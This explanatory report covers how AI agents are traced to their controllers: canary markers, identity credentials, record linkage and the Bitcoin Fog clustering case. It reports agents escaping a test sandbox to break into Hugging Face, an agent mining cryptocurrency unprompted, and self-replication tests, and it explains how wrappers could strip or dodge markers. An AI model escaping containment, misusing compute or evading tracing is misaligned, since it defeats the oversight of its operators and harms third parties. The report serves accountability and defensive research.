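All these methods assume that a person rented or stole the machines, but an agent might rent or steal machines itself. In 2023, Egan and Heim raised the possibility of a model that spreads like a computer worm and seeks more compute. They wanted checks to ensure that whoever gets access to compute is a legitimate legal entity.

RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK's AI Security Institute published in 2025, measured how well models could perform the steps needed to copy themselves to new machines. The models could start servers at a cloud host and write programs that spread by themselves, but they had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running reliably. The institute concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, but were improving quickly. Those models are now well out of date, so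 the results are weak evidence of what current agents can't do.

Agents can also misuse compute they already have. An Alibaba research team reported that ROME, an agent it was training, had diverted some chip capacity to mining cryptocurrency without being instructed to. The team found out after a cloud firewall flagged suspicious traffic from its training servers. Tracing the billing account would have led to the researchers, who owned it but had not ordered the mining.

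If an agent rents a server with money from its operator, the payment leads back to the operator. If it pays with money it has earned and keeps running after the operator tries to shut it down, the records may link all its copies without leading to anyone who can stop them. Identity checks would make it harder for an agent without a legal identity to rent servers on its own, although one with enough money could pay a person to pass them.

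## From an agent's visible behaviour to the account behind it

The methods for linking accounts at a model provider or cloud host need an account, a card or a server to start from. A shop that finds a fake review posted by an agent can't see which account is behind it, and the model provider that holds the account doesn't see the review. Until someone connects the two, investigators don't know whose payments and API keys to examine.

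*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains why the usual ways of tracing an agent to an account are not enough. Response times and vocabulary may reveal that a bot is present, but not which of a provider's millions of accounts runs it. A court can order a provider to hand over records, but investigators must first know which provider to ask and roughly which session (one continuous run of an agent's requests) they want.

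### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, spent several days examining an intrusion from opposite sides without knowing it was the same one. OpenAI had been testing the hacking abilities of its own models in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems, looking for material that would help them pass the test.

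| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of its production systems | Doesn't know that its agents are responsible |
| 16 July | Discloses the intrusion without naming a source | |
| 17 July | | Contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | | Investigates an alert on its internal systems and traces it to the test, but sees no link to Hugging Face |
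| 20 July | Confirms that its evidence matches OpenAI's | Finds Hugging Face credentials in files its agents had stored, and gets in touch |
| 21 July | | Discloses its role |

According to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events. The company could tell that the intruder was an autonomous agent, apparently built on a security research tool, but not whose agent it was.

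The agents had found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, so tracing those logins would have led to the users rather than to whoever controlled the agents. The agents also kept files in an account belonging to a customer of a third company, called Organization 1 in OpenAI's technical report.

Three details connected the two investigations. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found. It had also found the same storage account at Organization 1 and the hostname (network name) of an OpenAI server. Each detail alone has another possible explanation. Two intruders can steal the same credential, and an outsider might have routed an attack through a hacked OpenAI server. All three together are much harder to explain without a single intrusion.

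The SANS centre warned that OpenAI's first disclosure was self-reported and might also serve to advertise its models. OpenAI has since hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its main findings.

The match depended on OpenAI discovering what its own agents had done and contacting the victim, which the operator of a covert fleet would be very unlikely to do. This description of the match includes no payment record or API bill.

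### Marking what an agent reads

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to create matching evidence deliberately. For the shop with the fake review, it would work like this:

1. The shop reports the reviews to an authority, such as a police agency, that the model provider has already registered for this purpose.
2. The authority places distinctive content on a page that the agent is likely to read, and records when the agent reads it.
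3. The agent sends the page to its model, which puts the content in the provider's log.
4. The provider searches the sessions that were active around that time.
5. If it finds the content, it looks up the account. It can then warn or suspend the customer, or give the authority the customer's details if the law allows.

Chocron and colleagues call the planted content a canary. A lexical canary is an exact string, such as a random code, a filename or an order number, that the provider can find with a simple text search. A semantic canary is a feature of meaning or style, such as a web page that reads like a charity's or a person in a chat who keeps returning to one subject. The provider needs a classifier to recognise semantic canaries, but they are more likely to survive rewording.

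An operator who expects markers can put a program, called a wrapper, between the agent and its model to delete codes or rephrase everything the agent reads. Chocron and colleagues therefore recommend hiding markers in content that the agent needs. For example, an agent exploring a server needs filenames, so a wrapper that deleted them all would also stop the agent from doing its job.

One semantic marker would match too many strangers' sessions, so the authority plants several. It draws k features at random from a list of n, and the provider reports any session that contains at least m of them. Suppose the operator knows the list but not the draw, and the wrapper always removes the same s features. The match fails if the wrapper happens to remove at least k − m + 1 of the planted ones:

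P(no match) = Σ C(s, i) × C(n − s, k − i) ÷ C(n, k), summed from i = k − m + 1 to k

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 28 features on the list and 7 planted, the operator's chances of escaping are:

| Features the wrapper removes | If the provider requires 5 of the 7 | If it requires 2 of the 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 28 | 22% | 0.01% |
| 14 of 28 | 81% | 4% |
| 21 of 28 | 99.6% | 42% |

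These figures hold only if the classifier recognises every planted feature the wrapper leaves in. Requiring fewer matches makes detection much harder to escape, but more unrelated users' sessions will match by chance.

### How well the markers survived

Chocron and colleagues tested markers in conversations, on web pages and in hacking puzzles:

| Test | Marked sessions found without a wrapper | Found with a wrapper | Unmarked sessions that matched |
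|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic chats, one code | About 100% | About 20% | About 0% |
| Synthetic chats, 20 features planted, 7 required | About 100% | Over 97% | About 1% |
| Real web pages, 5 features planted, 3 required | Nearly 100% | 82% | None of about 7,000 |
| Hacking puzzles, 7 features planted, 5 required | 100% | 97%, or 84% if the wrapper knew the list | 3.8%, measured on 150 sessions |

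An agent without a wrapper is easy to trace with a single random code if the code reaches the model. Many web agents simplify a page before the model sees it, which can remove codes hidden in the page's metadata. Codes in the visible text survived much better, and every type got through more than 60% of the time in the harshest test.

The chat results may overstate how well detection survives rewording. One small model, Qwen 2.5-7B, wrote the conversations and inserted the features, a second copy did the rewording, and the detector read the same model's internal activity. Chocron and colleagues say future tests should mix models from different families.

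The paper's main claim is that an operator loses more than it gains by evading the markers. The best evidence comes from 15 practice websites with security flaws, where an agent had to break in and find a hidden string. The agent succeeded in 23 of 45 attempts without a wrapper, but in only 4 of 45 with a wrapper that removed anything resembling a tracking code. Even with the wrapper, 77% of the codes placed in filenames and 70% of those in visible identifiers reached the model. An operator using it would therefore lose most of the agent's usefulness and still risk being traced.

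However, the wrapper was another copy of the agent's own small model, so clumsy editing may explain some of the failures. A better wrapper could replace each identifier with a placeholder, store the original and put it back whenever the agent acts. The model would then never see the identifiers, and the agent might work almost as well.

The chat test also gives the claim little support. Codes that served a purpose in the conversation survived rewording about 20% of the time, no more often than random strings, even though the wrapper had instructions to preserve reference codes.

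The effect of evading semantic markers on an agent's performance is unclear. In a later round of the hacking test, the agent solved 46% of puzzles on unmarked pages. With features added and no wrapper, it solved 50% in one configuration and 21% in another. The success rates were too noisy to show how much the wrappers hurt performance.

An operator could also skip any page that shows suspiciously many of the listed features. Skipping pages with five or more would discard 63% of ordinary sessions at the detector setting behind the 3.8% figure, but only 4.7% at a stricter setting in the same results, where it would also discard at least 91% of marked sessions. An operator with a detector as good as the provider's could therefore avoid most markers while losing few ordinary sessions, though the shop would still benefit from the agent leaving.

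### False matches in a busy log

Suppose a provider has a million sessions open during the search window. If 1% of unmarked sessions match, as in the chat test, the provider gets 10,000 false matches along with the right one. At 3.8%, it gets 38,000. The web test produced no false matches in about 7,000 tries, but the true rate could still be 0.04%, or about 400 in a million.

Chocron and colleagues expect the provider to rank the matches and have people review the top ones, not to suspend accounts automatically. The authority could also mark the agent again with a new draw of features. If chance matches were independent across rounds, a second round would reduce 10,000 candidates to 100, and a third would leave about one. They probably aren't fully independent, because a long and varied session is more likely to match in every round. A random code avoids this problem because an unrelated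 user's session will almost never contain it by chance.

Even an exact match can lead to the wrong person, because a marker shows which account's model received the text, not which account did the harm. Another customer's shopping assistant may have read the same page, although the shop can prevent this by showing each visitor a different code. A harder case is a scam victim who pastes the scammer's conversation into a chatbot to ask for advice, because the victim's session then contains the same markers, perhaps within minutes. The provider has to look at what each account was doing before it accuses anyone.

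The time needed to search for exact codes seems manageable. Chocron and colleagues tested search speed only for these codes, on between 2,000 and 13,000 sessions, and the time grew in proportion to the number of sessions. Searching the numbered tokens that a model takes as input was about twice as fast as searching characters. A provider can divide this work among many machines. Semantic markers need more preparation, because the provider has to run a classifier on every session in the window and keep the text or saved model activity that the classifier reads.

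### Cooperation, logs and a hosted model

The protocol assumes that the provider searches honestly and doesn't warn the customer. The authority usually won't know which company runs the agent's model, so it has to ask several. If it finds nothing, the agent may be using a provider that refused to take part.

A search for a stolen key would still lead to the key's owner, but a reseller should leave a more distinctive pattern. Agents usually resend the earlier conversation with each new request, so if a reseller spreads an agent's requests over many accounts, the same marker will appear under many of them. This would expose the reseller's accounts, but not the customer.

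The provider also needs logs. Azure's 30-day limit would be ample if the authority asked promptly, but some customers can turn off storage altogether. Where logs exist, the authority may not have to plant a marker. Chocron and colleagues note that any passage the agent has read can serve as one if it's long enough to be unique. Hugging Face could in principle have chosen text from the private files that the agents downloaded and asked providers to search for it. OpenAI would have had to search its own research systems too, since the agents weren't running on a customer's account.

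If the authority can't contact an agent directly, it has to guess where the agent will go next. This is easy when an agent keeps returning to one shop or harassing one person. It is harder when the agent merely prefers a certain kind of target, and Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully tested such cases.

When an operator runs a downloaded model, no provider has logs to search. Chocron and colleagues reply that even sophisticated attackers accept the risk of using a hosted model because it is more capable. They cite an espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code against about thirty targets. Their argument is reasonable for difficult hacking, but writing fake reviews doesn't require the best model available.

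### From one agent to a fleet

Chocron and colleagues trace one session at a time. They say tracing a coordinated campaign would mean combining the results for several agents, which they haven't tested. The provider could do this by checking whether the accounts it finds share billing details, as it does to find customers with several accounts.

Suppose the shop suspects ten reviewers, and the authority shows each a different random code. The provider might find one of these patterns:

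| What the provider finds | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| All ten codes under one account | One customer pays for all ten agents |
| Ten accounts, all charged to one card | One owner, or an employer paying for its staff |
| Ten accounts with no details in common | Independent customers, or a careful operator |
| Each code under dozens of accounts | A reseller |
| Several codes in the same session | One program handles what several agents read |

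The last pattern would be especially useful, because a session containing pages shown to three supposedly unrelated reviewers is direct evidence that something coordinates them. But the provider would have to rule out a moderation service or a researcher who had collected the pages.

If all 200 agents use one account, the authority would need only one successful marker for the provider to find the rest, including trading agents that never visited the shop. If the operator has spread the agents over 200 unconnected accounts, each successful marker would lead the provider to only one agent.

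Semantic markers would make this harder because each search would also return thousands of unrelated accounts. An account with one open session is very unlikely to appear in all ten searches by chance, but a customer-service company with thousands of open sessions probably would, so the provider would have to adjust for how many sessions each customer runs.

### Agents that name a responsible party

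Investigators wouldn't need markers if every agent carried a credential naming the person or company responsible for it. This is the "identity binding" that Chan, Wei and colleagues compare to number plates. Payment companies have gone furthest in building it, because they need to know who agreed to a purchase.

Google's AP2 uses signed records of the user's consent, called mandates. According to GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026), the user either confirms each transaction or sets rules in advance that let the agent buy without asking again. The mandates are supposed to form a trail from the user's intention to the payment that nobody can later deny. They would help the shop if an agent bought something, but not if it only left a review, because there would be no purchase to authorise.

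GLEIF, the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation, oversees a system of codes that identify companies and other organisations. It proposes an Agent Mandate Credential, which would state what an agent may do and let others check the chain of authority back to a registered organisation. The credential would also limit how much authority the agent could hand on when it passed work to another agent. GLEIF would benefit from wider use of its codes.

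GLEIF considers it more important to know who authorised an agent, for how long and within what limits than to give the agent a permanent identity first, since its model, tools and instructions keep changing. This focus on authorisation is close to what Arbel and colleagues call thin identity.

Banks and payment companies have begun trying out such checks under the name "know your agent". PYMNTS's *Hong Kong Tests ‘Know Your Agent’ Controls in Payment Workflows* (2026) reported in August that Hong Kong was starting to test ways to identify agents that act for bank customers. Daly (2026), in *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud*, describes two further pilots:

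- **Visa, BILL and Billtrust:** An agent starts an invoice payment, Billtrust authenticates it through Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, and BILL completes the payment. Visa (2025) introduced the protocol to help merchants tell verified agents from malicious bots. The pilot began in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Launches Agentic Payments Pilot With BILL and Billtrust* (2026).
- **Hyundai Card and Kinexys, J.P. Morgan's blockchain unit:** A Hyundai Card agent managed a euro account in Frankfurt under a signed mandate and could request currency trades. Kinexys checked the agent's identity and authority, then its own agent could carry out the trade, refer it to a person or refuse it.

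In both pilots, the companies already know each other and the agents have narrow tasks. The Hyundai Card test had one agent on each side. Daly thinks the industry is still far from having agents that choose suppliers and negotiate on their own.

Honest controllers have good reasons to declare their agents. A fraud system may block a purchase made at 3 a.m. from a cloud server, although this is normal for an agent. A credential could prevent this false alarm, and it also gives a shop someone to contact when an agent misbehaves.

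### Controllers who won't declare

The operator of a covert fleet can leave the credentials out. Eighty of its agents post on social networks, where they can pose as people. A rule that agents must identify themselves doesn't help a site that can't tell which visitors are agents. Entries in the ERC-8004 registries are also voluntary.

Declaration can still make the agents that don't declare easier to find. Suppose a shop has 10,000 automated visitors, 50 of them from one undeclared fleet, and uses a linking method that finds 60% of the fleet but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It flags 30 of the fleet's agents and about 500 others, so only 6% of the visitors it flags belong to the fleet. If 9,000 of the others declare a responsible party and the shop excludes them, the method wrongly flags only about 48 visitors, and the fleet's share of those flagged rises to 39%. The real gain would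 probably be smaller, because some people avoid credentials for privacy, and the visitors left undeclared may look more suspicious than average.

Companies can also refuse undeclared agents. In November 2026, JPMorgan Chase was blocking agents that tried to shop with a card number their user had given them, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). Such a block pushes honest users to adopt an approved system. To get around it, a dishonest operator would have to make the agent pass for the cardholder or obtain a credential by deception.

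Credentials can mislead investigators as much as bills can. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face with other people's logins, and an agent that used a stolen signing key would similarly identify the victim as the responsible party. GLEIF wants credentials to expire and companies to be able to revoke them immediately, which would limit the damage once someone noticed the theft. An operator could also set up a shell company and get a genuine credential in its name. Investigators would then have a company registration and perhaps the card that paid for it, but would still have to find out who was behind the company.

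## How strong the combined evidence is

Two accounts may share a payment card and also connect from the same network block (a range of neighbouring IP addresses). Together, these matches might prove that one person owns both accounts, though neither does alone. Statisticians combine such clues with a method called probabilistic record linkage. Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter set out its mathematics in *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969) to help decide when entries in two files describe the same person.

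### Turning matches into odds

The method compares two accounts at a time and uses two frequencies for each attribute. The first, m, is how often the attribute matches in pairs with a common owner. The second, u, is how often it matches in unrelated pairs. Each match multiplies the odds of common ownership by m/u:

odds after = odds before × (m₁ ÷ u₁) × (m₂ ÷ u₂) × …

In an invented example, a provider has 100,000 accounts. The fleet owns 200 of them, and each of the other 99,800 has a different owner. The fleet's accounts form 19,900 of the roughly 5 billion possible pairs, so the odds that a random pair has one owner are about 1 to 251,000.

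Suppose 30% of the fleet's pairs share a card (m = 0.3), compared with one in a million unrelated pairs (u = 0.000001). Half of the fleet's pairs share a network block (m = 0.5), compared with one in a thousand unrelated pairs (u = 0.001). If the two kinds of match are independent, the numbers work out like this:

| Pairs that share | Fleet pairs | Unrelated pairs | Odds of one owner | Probability |
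|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything or nothing | 19,900 | About 5 billion | 1 to 251,000 | 0.0004% |
| A card | 5,970 | 5,000 | 1.2 to 1 | 54% |
| A card and a network block | 2,985 | 5 | About 600 to 1 | 99.8% |

The shared card multiplies the odds that two agents have the same controller by 300,000, but this raises the probability to only 54% because unrelated pairs far outnumber related ones. The network block multiplies the odds by another 500.

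A mismatch also multiplies the odds, by (1 − m)/(1 − u). For the card this factor is about 0.7, because most pairs of accounts within the fleet have different cards. Finding different cards on two accounts is therefore weak evidence that they have different owners.

The result also depends on how the search began. If the provider already knows that one account belongs to the fleet and compares it with all the others, the odds that any one of them is also in the fleet start at 199 to 99,800, or about 1 to 500. A shared card then raises the probability to 99.8%, even without the network block. This is a good reason to start from a confirmed account instead of searching all 5 billion pairs.

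Fellegi and Sunter proposed two thresholds. The program links pairs that score above the upper one, rejects pairs below the lower one, and leaves those in between for a person to review.

A provider can estimate u fairly easily, because nearly all random pairs of its accounts are unrelated. Estimating m is harder, because it requires pairs known to have one owner. Most of those will come from fleets the provider has already caught, whose owners were probably more careless than the ones it hasn't caught.

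### When two matches have one cause

The 99.8% figure assumes that unrelated accounts that share a card are no more likely than other unrelated accounts to share a network block. A single reseller can make that assumption badly wrong.

Suppose 100 of the strangers bought their accounts from one reseller, which pays for all of them with one card and sends all their traffic through one network block. These accounts form 4,950 pairs, nearly all of the 5,000 unrelated pairs that share a card. All 4,950 also share a network block, so the second test removes almost none of the unrelated pairs. About 2,985 fleet pairs and 4,950 unrelated pairs pass both tests, so the probability that a pair passing both has a common owner is only 38%.

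The reseller's customers always share a network block, while the fleet's agents do so only half the time. Among accounts with a common card, a shared block therefore makes the reseller slightly more likely, so the network match lowers the probability that the accounts belong to the fleet from 54%.

The analyst wouldn't notice this error from the overall frequencies, because about 5 million unrelated pairs share a network block, and 4,950 more or fewer would hardly change u. The analyst has to measure how often the block matches among unrelated pairs that already share a card. The same error can occur when an employer pays for its staff's accounts or a custodial platform funds its customers' agents from one treasury.

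Evidence from something the reseller doesn't supply can help. Suppose the reseller's customers rent their own servers, and the analyst finds the same rare TLS certificate on some accounts' servers. If 20% of fleet pairs share a certificate in this way but only one in 10,000 unrelated pairs do, even among the reseller's customers, then about 597 fleet pairs and an average of 0.5 unrelated pairs pass all three tests. The probability that a pair passing all three is a fleet pair rises to 99.9%.

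However, those 597 pairs are only 3% of the fleet's 19,900 pairs. The analyst can reach more of the fleet by following links from one account to the next, but then one false link can merge different controllers' accounts into a single cluster.

Funding, accounts and hosting provide separate evidence only if different companies supply them. If one platform sells wallets, model access and servers together, unrelated customers could match on all three. Before multiplying two likelihood ratios, an analyst needs to check whether one supplier could have caused both matches.

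### Other explanations for a match

A common supplier is one of several innocent or misleading reasons for accounts to match:

| Explanation | Why unrelated accounts match | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Common supplier | A reseller, employer or platform gives them the same card, funder or server | The supplier's records show a single customer |
| Common software template | Their owners installed the same tool and kept its settings | The accounts share details that a fresh copy of the tool doesn't contain |
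| Copied behaviour | Their owners follow the same guide, or copy a successful account | The accounts act together before anyone could have seen what to copy |
| Deliberate framing | Somebody planted the match | Only the owner could have created the record, for example by signing with a private key |

Templates can produce a huge number of matching descriptions. In the ERC-8004 registries, 49,187 agents have the same description apart from their names, which makes about 1.2 billion matching pairs. A program that treated a shared description as a rare coincidence would count every pair as evidence of a common controller.

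Record linkage is least useful when someone wants to frame an innocent owner, because u measures how often strangers match by accident, and a framer can create a match at will. On a blockchain this may be very cheap. An agent that makes only x402 payments may never receive any ether, so a stranger who sends it a fraction of a cent's worth becomes its first funder. If that stranger has also funded a known spam operation, a careless analyst might attribute the agent to that operation.

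Payments out of an agent's wallet are better evidence than payments into it, because a framer would have to steal the wallet's private key to make an outgoing payment.

### Common ownership and coordination

Even if it were certain that the agents had the same owner, they might not be working together. One person may own an agent that trades cryptocurrency and another that books restaurants, with nothing in common except who pays for them. A large company may have hundreds of agents in departments that don't know about each other.

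Agents with different owners can also coordinate, as strangers do in a CoinJoin. For example, rival businesses might have their agents exchange messages and agree on prices.

Agents may not even need to exchange messages to act in parallel. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), the economists Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello had learning programs set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price and to punish a competitor that cut its price, although they could not communicate and nobody had instructed them to collude. The programs were far simpler than today's AI agents and the market was artificial, but the experiment shows that parallel behaviour doesn't require a common controller or even an agreement.

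Planted markers like those Chocron and colleagues propose could also help test for coordination. If a shop quotes a fake price to one browsing agent and three other agents then mention that price, the information has passed between them somehow. But the agents could still belong to different people who share a data feed.

Whether common ownership or coordination matters depends on the rule at issue. A website that allows one account per person needs evidence of common ownership, whether or not the accounts coordinate. A competition authority investigating price-fixing usually needs evidence that the businesses are separate and that they agreed to coordinate.

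### Clustering on trial in the Bitcoin Fog case

The prosecution of Roman Sterlingov for running the mixer Bitcoin Fog led to an unusually detailed court ruling on address clustering. US agents arrested Sterlingov, a Swedish and Russian citizen, in April 2021. According to Midpage's *United States v. Sterlingov* (2021), the government traced about $78 million in direct transactions to darknet markets and alleged that the service had mixed more than 1.2 million bitcoin, worth about $335 million at the time of the transactions.

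The prosecution had to prove both that particular addresses belonged to Bitcoin Fog and that Sterlingov ran it. For the first, it relied heavily on Reactor, Chainalysis's tracing software. *When blockchain analytics meet the 'Daubert' test* (Schwinger, 2024) describes three methods Reactor uses to cluster addresses: applying the multi-input heuristic, looking for transaction patterns characteristic of a particular service, and using outside information such as leaked data and court documents.

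Sterlingov's lawyers called Chainalysis's Reactor software "junk science" and asked the judge to exclude it, pointing out that nobody had measured its error rate. Elizabeth Bisbee of Chainalysis, one of the government's experts, testified that she knew of no published work on Reactor's accuracy, according to CoinDesk's *Chainalysis Investigations Lead Is Unaware of Scientific Evidence the Surveillance Software Works* (2023). This opinion piece is hostile to Chainalysis, but it cites a statement in which the company confirmed that it had not recorded overall rates of false positives and false negatives. Chainalysis reportedly judged accuracy by customer feedback, which is a poor substitute because customers often don't know who owns an address either.

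Chainalysis also resisted requests for its source code, according to Accounting Today's *Wall Street-backed crypto tracer under attack ahead of trial*. At the court's urging, however, the defence received a more detailed account of the behavioural heuristics, according to a court text reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy.

In US federal courts, a judge decides whether expert evidence is reliable enough for a jury to hear. Rule 702 of the evidence rules requires the side offering it to show that this is more likely than not. The Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision listed four factors for judges to consider. On 29 February 2024, Judge Randolph Moss admitted the clustering evidence after considering all four, as Schwinger recounts:

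| Factor | What the court relied on |
|---|---|
| Has anyone tested the method? | Experts on both sides largely reproduced Reactor's results |
| Has it had peer review? | Academics widely accept the multi-input heuristic |
| What is its error rate? | No recorded rate, but test transactions, another company's software and the defence expert's analysis supported the results |
| Do specialists accept it? | Police and businesses widely rely on blockchain tracing, and on Chainalysis in particular |

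In its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found substantial evidence that Chainalysis's software was highly reliable and, if anything, too cautious about adding addresses. The court acknowledged that some of the heuristics had not been peer reviewed and that Chainalysis kept no central record of errors. It also noted that anyone with enough time could check a particular cluster by hand against the public ledger.

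Being able to check a cluster by hand is an advantage over secret evidence, but the check only shows that the software applied its rules correctly. It doesn't show that the rules identify the right owner. Neither does a similar cluster from another company's software if it uses the same heuristic.

The test transactions are better evidence because they don't depend on the software. FBI agents used Bitcoin Fog themselves and worked out by hand that five addresses belonged to it. Reactor had found four of them. But five addresses are too few to measure recall well. A method that finds anywhere from about 30% to 99% of a service's addresses could plausibly find four out of five. The test also provides almost no evidence about precision, because it didn't check whether Reactor had added strangers' addresses to the cluster.

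One government expert said she was unaware of any false positives, but the company had not kept a record of them, so her statement is less reassuring.

The defence expert, Jonelle Still, worked for CipherTrace, a competing tracing company owned by Mastercard. She called Chainalysis's attributions "unverifiable", Fortune (2024) reported, but agreed that the multi-input heuristic was highly reliable. She described the behavioural heuristic as error-prone. The court gave this criticism little weight because CipherTrace was developing its own version of the behavioural heuristic. But a company may build a method that it knows makes errors, so the court's reason doesn't answer the criticism.

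The jury convicted Sterlingov in 2024, and the judge sentenced him to twelve and a half years in prison. The judge also ordered him to forfeit $395.6 million and an interest in a Bitcoin Fog wallet holding about 1,345 bitcoin, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

### Was Sterlingov the operator or a customer?

Sterlingov says he only used Bitcoin Fog and never ran it. Many of the records that connect him to the service don't distinguish a customer from an operator. For example, Kappos and colleagues followed a peel chain that earlier change heuristics could not have followed, from an exchange account associated with him to a deposit at Bitcoin Fog. But a customer is about as likely as an operator to make such a deposit, so the ratio of m to u is close to one if the alternative is that he was a customer.

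Midpage lists other, more specific evidence: payments for the service's domain name, recovery data from Google accounts, and small "beta-test" transactions from Sterlingov's account at the exchange Mt. Gox. If those transactions took place before the service opened, an ordinary customer is unlikely to have made them.

At the appeal hearing in May 2026, the judges questioned a different piece of evidence. Logins to an account in Sterlingov's name at Liberty Reserve, a payment service, had come from the same IP address as logins to other accounts that had dealt with Bitcoin Fog. The government's expert had said one person was likely using all the accounts. L33tz and Baydakova report in *Sterlingov Appeal* that a judge asked how often separate people on the same VPN or WiFi network would overlap like this, and said the record contained no such baseline.

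The judge was asking for u, the probability that two unrelated users would produce the same overlap. Suppose one person who used both accounts would produce it half the time. If one in 1,000 unrelated pairs of users would also produce it, the overlap multiplies by 500 the odds that one person used both accounts. If both accounts used a busy VPN and one in ten unrelated pairs would overlap, it multiplies those odds by only five. Defence experts had argued that the address probably did belong to a VPN.

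The government replied that the logins were sometimes only a minute apart. Once, somebody logged in to Sterlingov's account, then to one connected with Bitcoin Fog, then to Sterlingov's again. This makes a coincidence less likely, but how much less is hard to say without knowing how many people used the address. The number of comparisons the investigators made also matters. If they compared the suspicious logins with those of 10,000 people, and one in 1,000 overlapped by chance, they would find about ten innocent matches.

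The prosecution also argued that the payments for the domain name were independent of the IP analysis. L33tz and Baydakova, who write for an outlet that campaigns for financial privacy, dispute this because they say the money passed through an account called "shoremint", which investigators had tied to Sterlingov partly through IP addresses. If so, a mistake about the IP addresses would weaken both pieces of evidence, much as one reseller can cause two matches. The prosecution also cited a login to that account from Gothenburg, where Sterlingov lived, on the day he allegedly bought the domain. About 600,000 people live in Gothenburg, so the login reduces the number of possible users but doesn't identify one.

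The appeals court nevertheless accepted the forensic evidence and upheld the conviction. It also found that the government had adequately tied Sterlingov's conduct to Washington, D.C., according to Law360. US prosecutors can therefore win a case that uses clustering even if the software has no recorded error rate. The ruling on Reactor concerned Bitcoin addresses, so it doesn't show that courts would accept other linking methods, such as first funders or shared API accounts.

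Other US rulings add less evidence than one might expect from how many there are. In *United States v. Crater*, an expert used blockchain analysis to show that a supposed cryptocurrency wasn't on any public blockchain. In *SEC v. Balina*, nobody disputed who owned the defendant's Ethereum address. Neither case required a court to decide whether a clustering rule identifies owners correctly. In *SEC v. Terraform Labs*, the judge excluded an expert who could not name any blockchain tools he had used professionally, so the exclusion was about the witness rather than the method.

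### How much proof each decision needs

A cluster that is good enough for one purpose may be far too weak for another. In the United States, the main standards are:

| Decision | Who makes it | Proof needed |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend an account | The company | Whatever its terms and the applicable law require |
| Seize funds under a warrant | A judge, usually after hearing only the government | Probable cause |
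| Keep the funds through civil forfeiture | A court | More likely than not |
| Let a jury hear the clustering evidence | The trial judge | More likely than not that the evidence is reliable |
| Convict | The jury | Beyond reasonable doubt |

A company can set its threshold for suspensions by comparing the harm of wrongly suspending an honest customer with the harm of leaving one of the fleet's accounts open. If the first does nine times as much harm as the second, the company should suspend an account only when the probability that it belongs to the fleet is above 90%. In the invented example, a shared card alone would justify a closer look or an identity check but not a suspension.

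The company also has to consider how many accounts it is suspending at once. If it suspends 200 accounts and each has a 99% chance of belonging to the fleet, it should expect to suspend about two innocent customers. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 200 suspensions are correct is 13%. A quick appeals process could limit the damage if the company tells customers enough about the evidence to dispute it.

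Freezing or seizing money does more harm, because the owner may be unable to pay bills while the case continues. Yet US investigators need relatively little proof at first. In a seizure application published by the U.S. Department of Justice (2024), the officer swears to having "reason to believe" that the property is subject to forfeiture. Schwinger notes that evidence for a warrant does not have to meet the *Daubert* standard, so a judge may approve a warrant based on clustering that no court has examined for reliability.

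The risk is greatest when investigators seize everything in a cluster. Müller and colleagues warn prosecutors and judges that reliability varies with the service and how one measures it. In their test, precision for full clusters was only 36%. Investigators could reduce the risk by seizing only funds they can trace to the offence, or addresses supported by a second kind of evidence.

Whoever holds the funds also needs a chance to respond, because an exchange may be the only party that can explain whose money is at an address. According to Kyrrex's lawyers at the Brooke Law Group (2026), England's Court of Appeal set aside a judgment in *Jones v Persons Unknown* that had taken 98.2 bitcoin from Kyrrex, an exchange that had never been a party to the case.

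Judge Moss admitted the clustering evidence after deciding that it was probably reliable enough for the jury to consider. He did not rule that it proved Sterlingov's guilt, and the defence could still challenge it in front of the jury. The rule's official notes say the judge should receive an estimate of the error rate where possible. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire reads the notes to mean that a known error rate is preferable but not always available.

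The 99.8% in the invented example would not by itself be proof beyond reasonable doubt. Courts don't define that standard as a percentage, and the figure covers only whether two accounts have the same owner. A prosecutor would also have to prove who the owner is, and that this person directed the agents' actions and had the knowledge or intent the offence requires.

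## Privacy costs, and designs that reveal less

To find the fleet's 200 accounts among 100,000, a provider has to compare the cards and network addresses of the other 99,800 customers too. Nearly everyone whose records it examines has done nothing wrong, and those records can reveal a lot about them even without their names.

### What purchase records reveal

De Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues studied three months of credit card records for 1.1 million people in *Unique in the shopping mall* (2015). The records contained no names or account numbers, but all purchases on one card carried the same random number (MIT Media Lab, *Unique in the Shopping Mall*). Four purchases, each described only by place and time, were enough to single out 90% of the people. Knowing a purchase's price increased the risk of reidentification by 22% on average, and making the data coarser gave people little extra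 anonymity.

To see why so few purchases are enough to single someone out, suppose 200 of the 1.1 million people used a card at a certain bakery on Monday, and 200 used one at a certain petrol station on Thursday. If the two groups were unrelated, we would expect only 0.04 people to be in both, so someone who did both would probably be the only one. Real shopping habits overlap because neighbours use the same shops, so it usually takes more than two purchases.

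Singling out a card doesn't identify its owner. Someone would first have to learn of the four purchases elsewhere, for example from receipts or social media posts. The match could still be wrong, because someone outside the data on 1.1 million cardholders may fit the same four purchases. But after a correct match, the card's random number links the person to every other purchase on it. A blockchain address that an agent reuses links its payments in the same way, and anyone can download the records.

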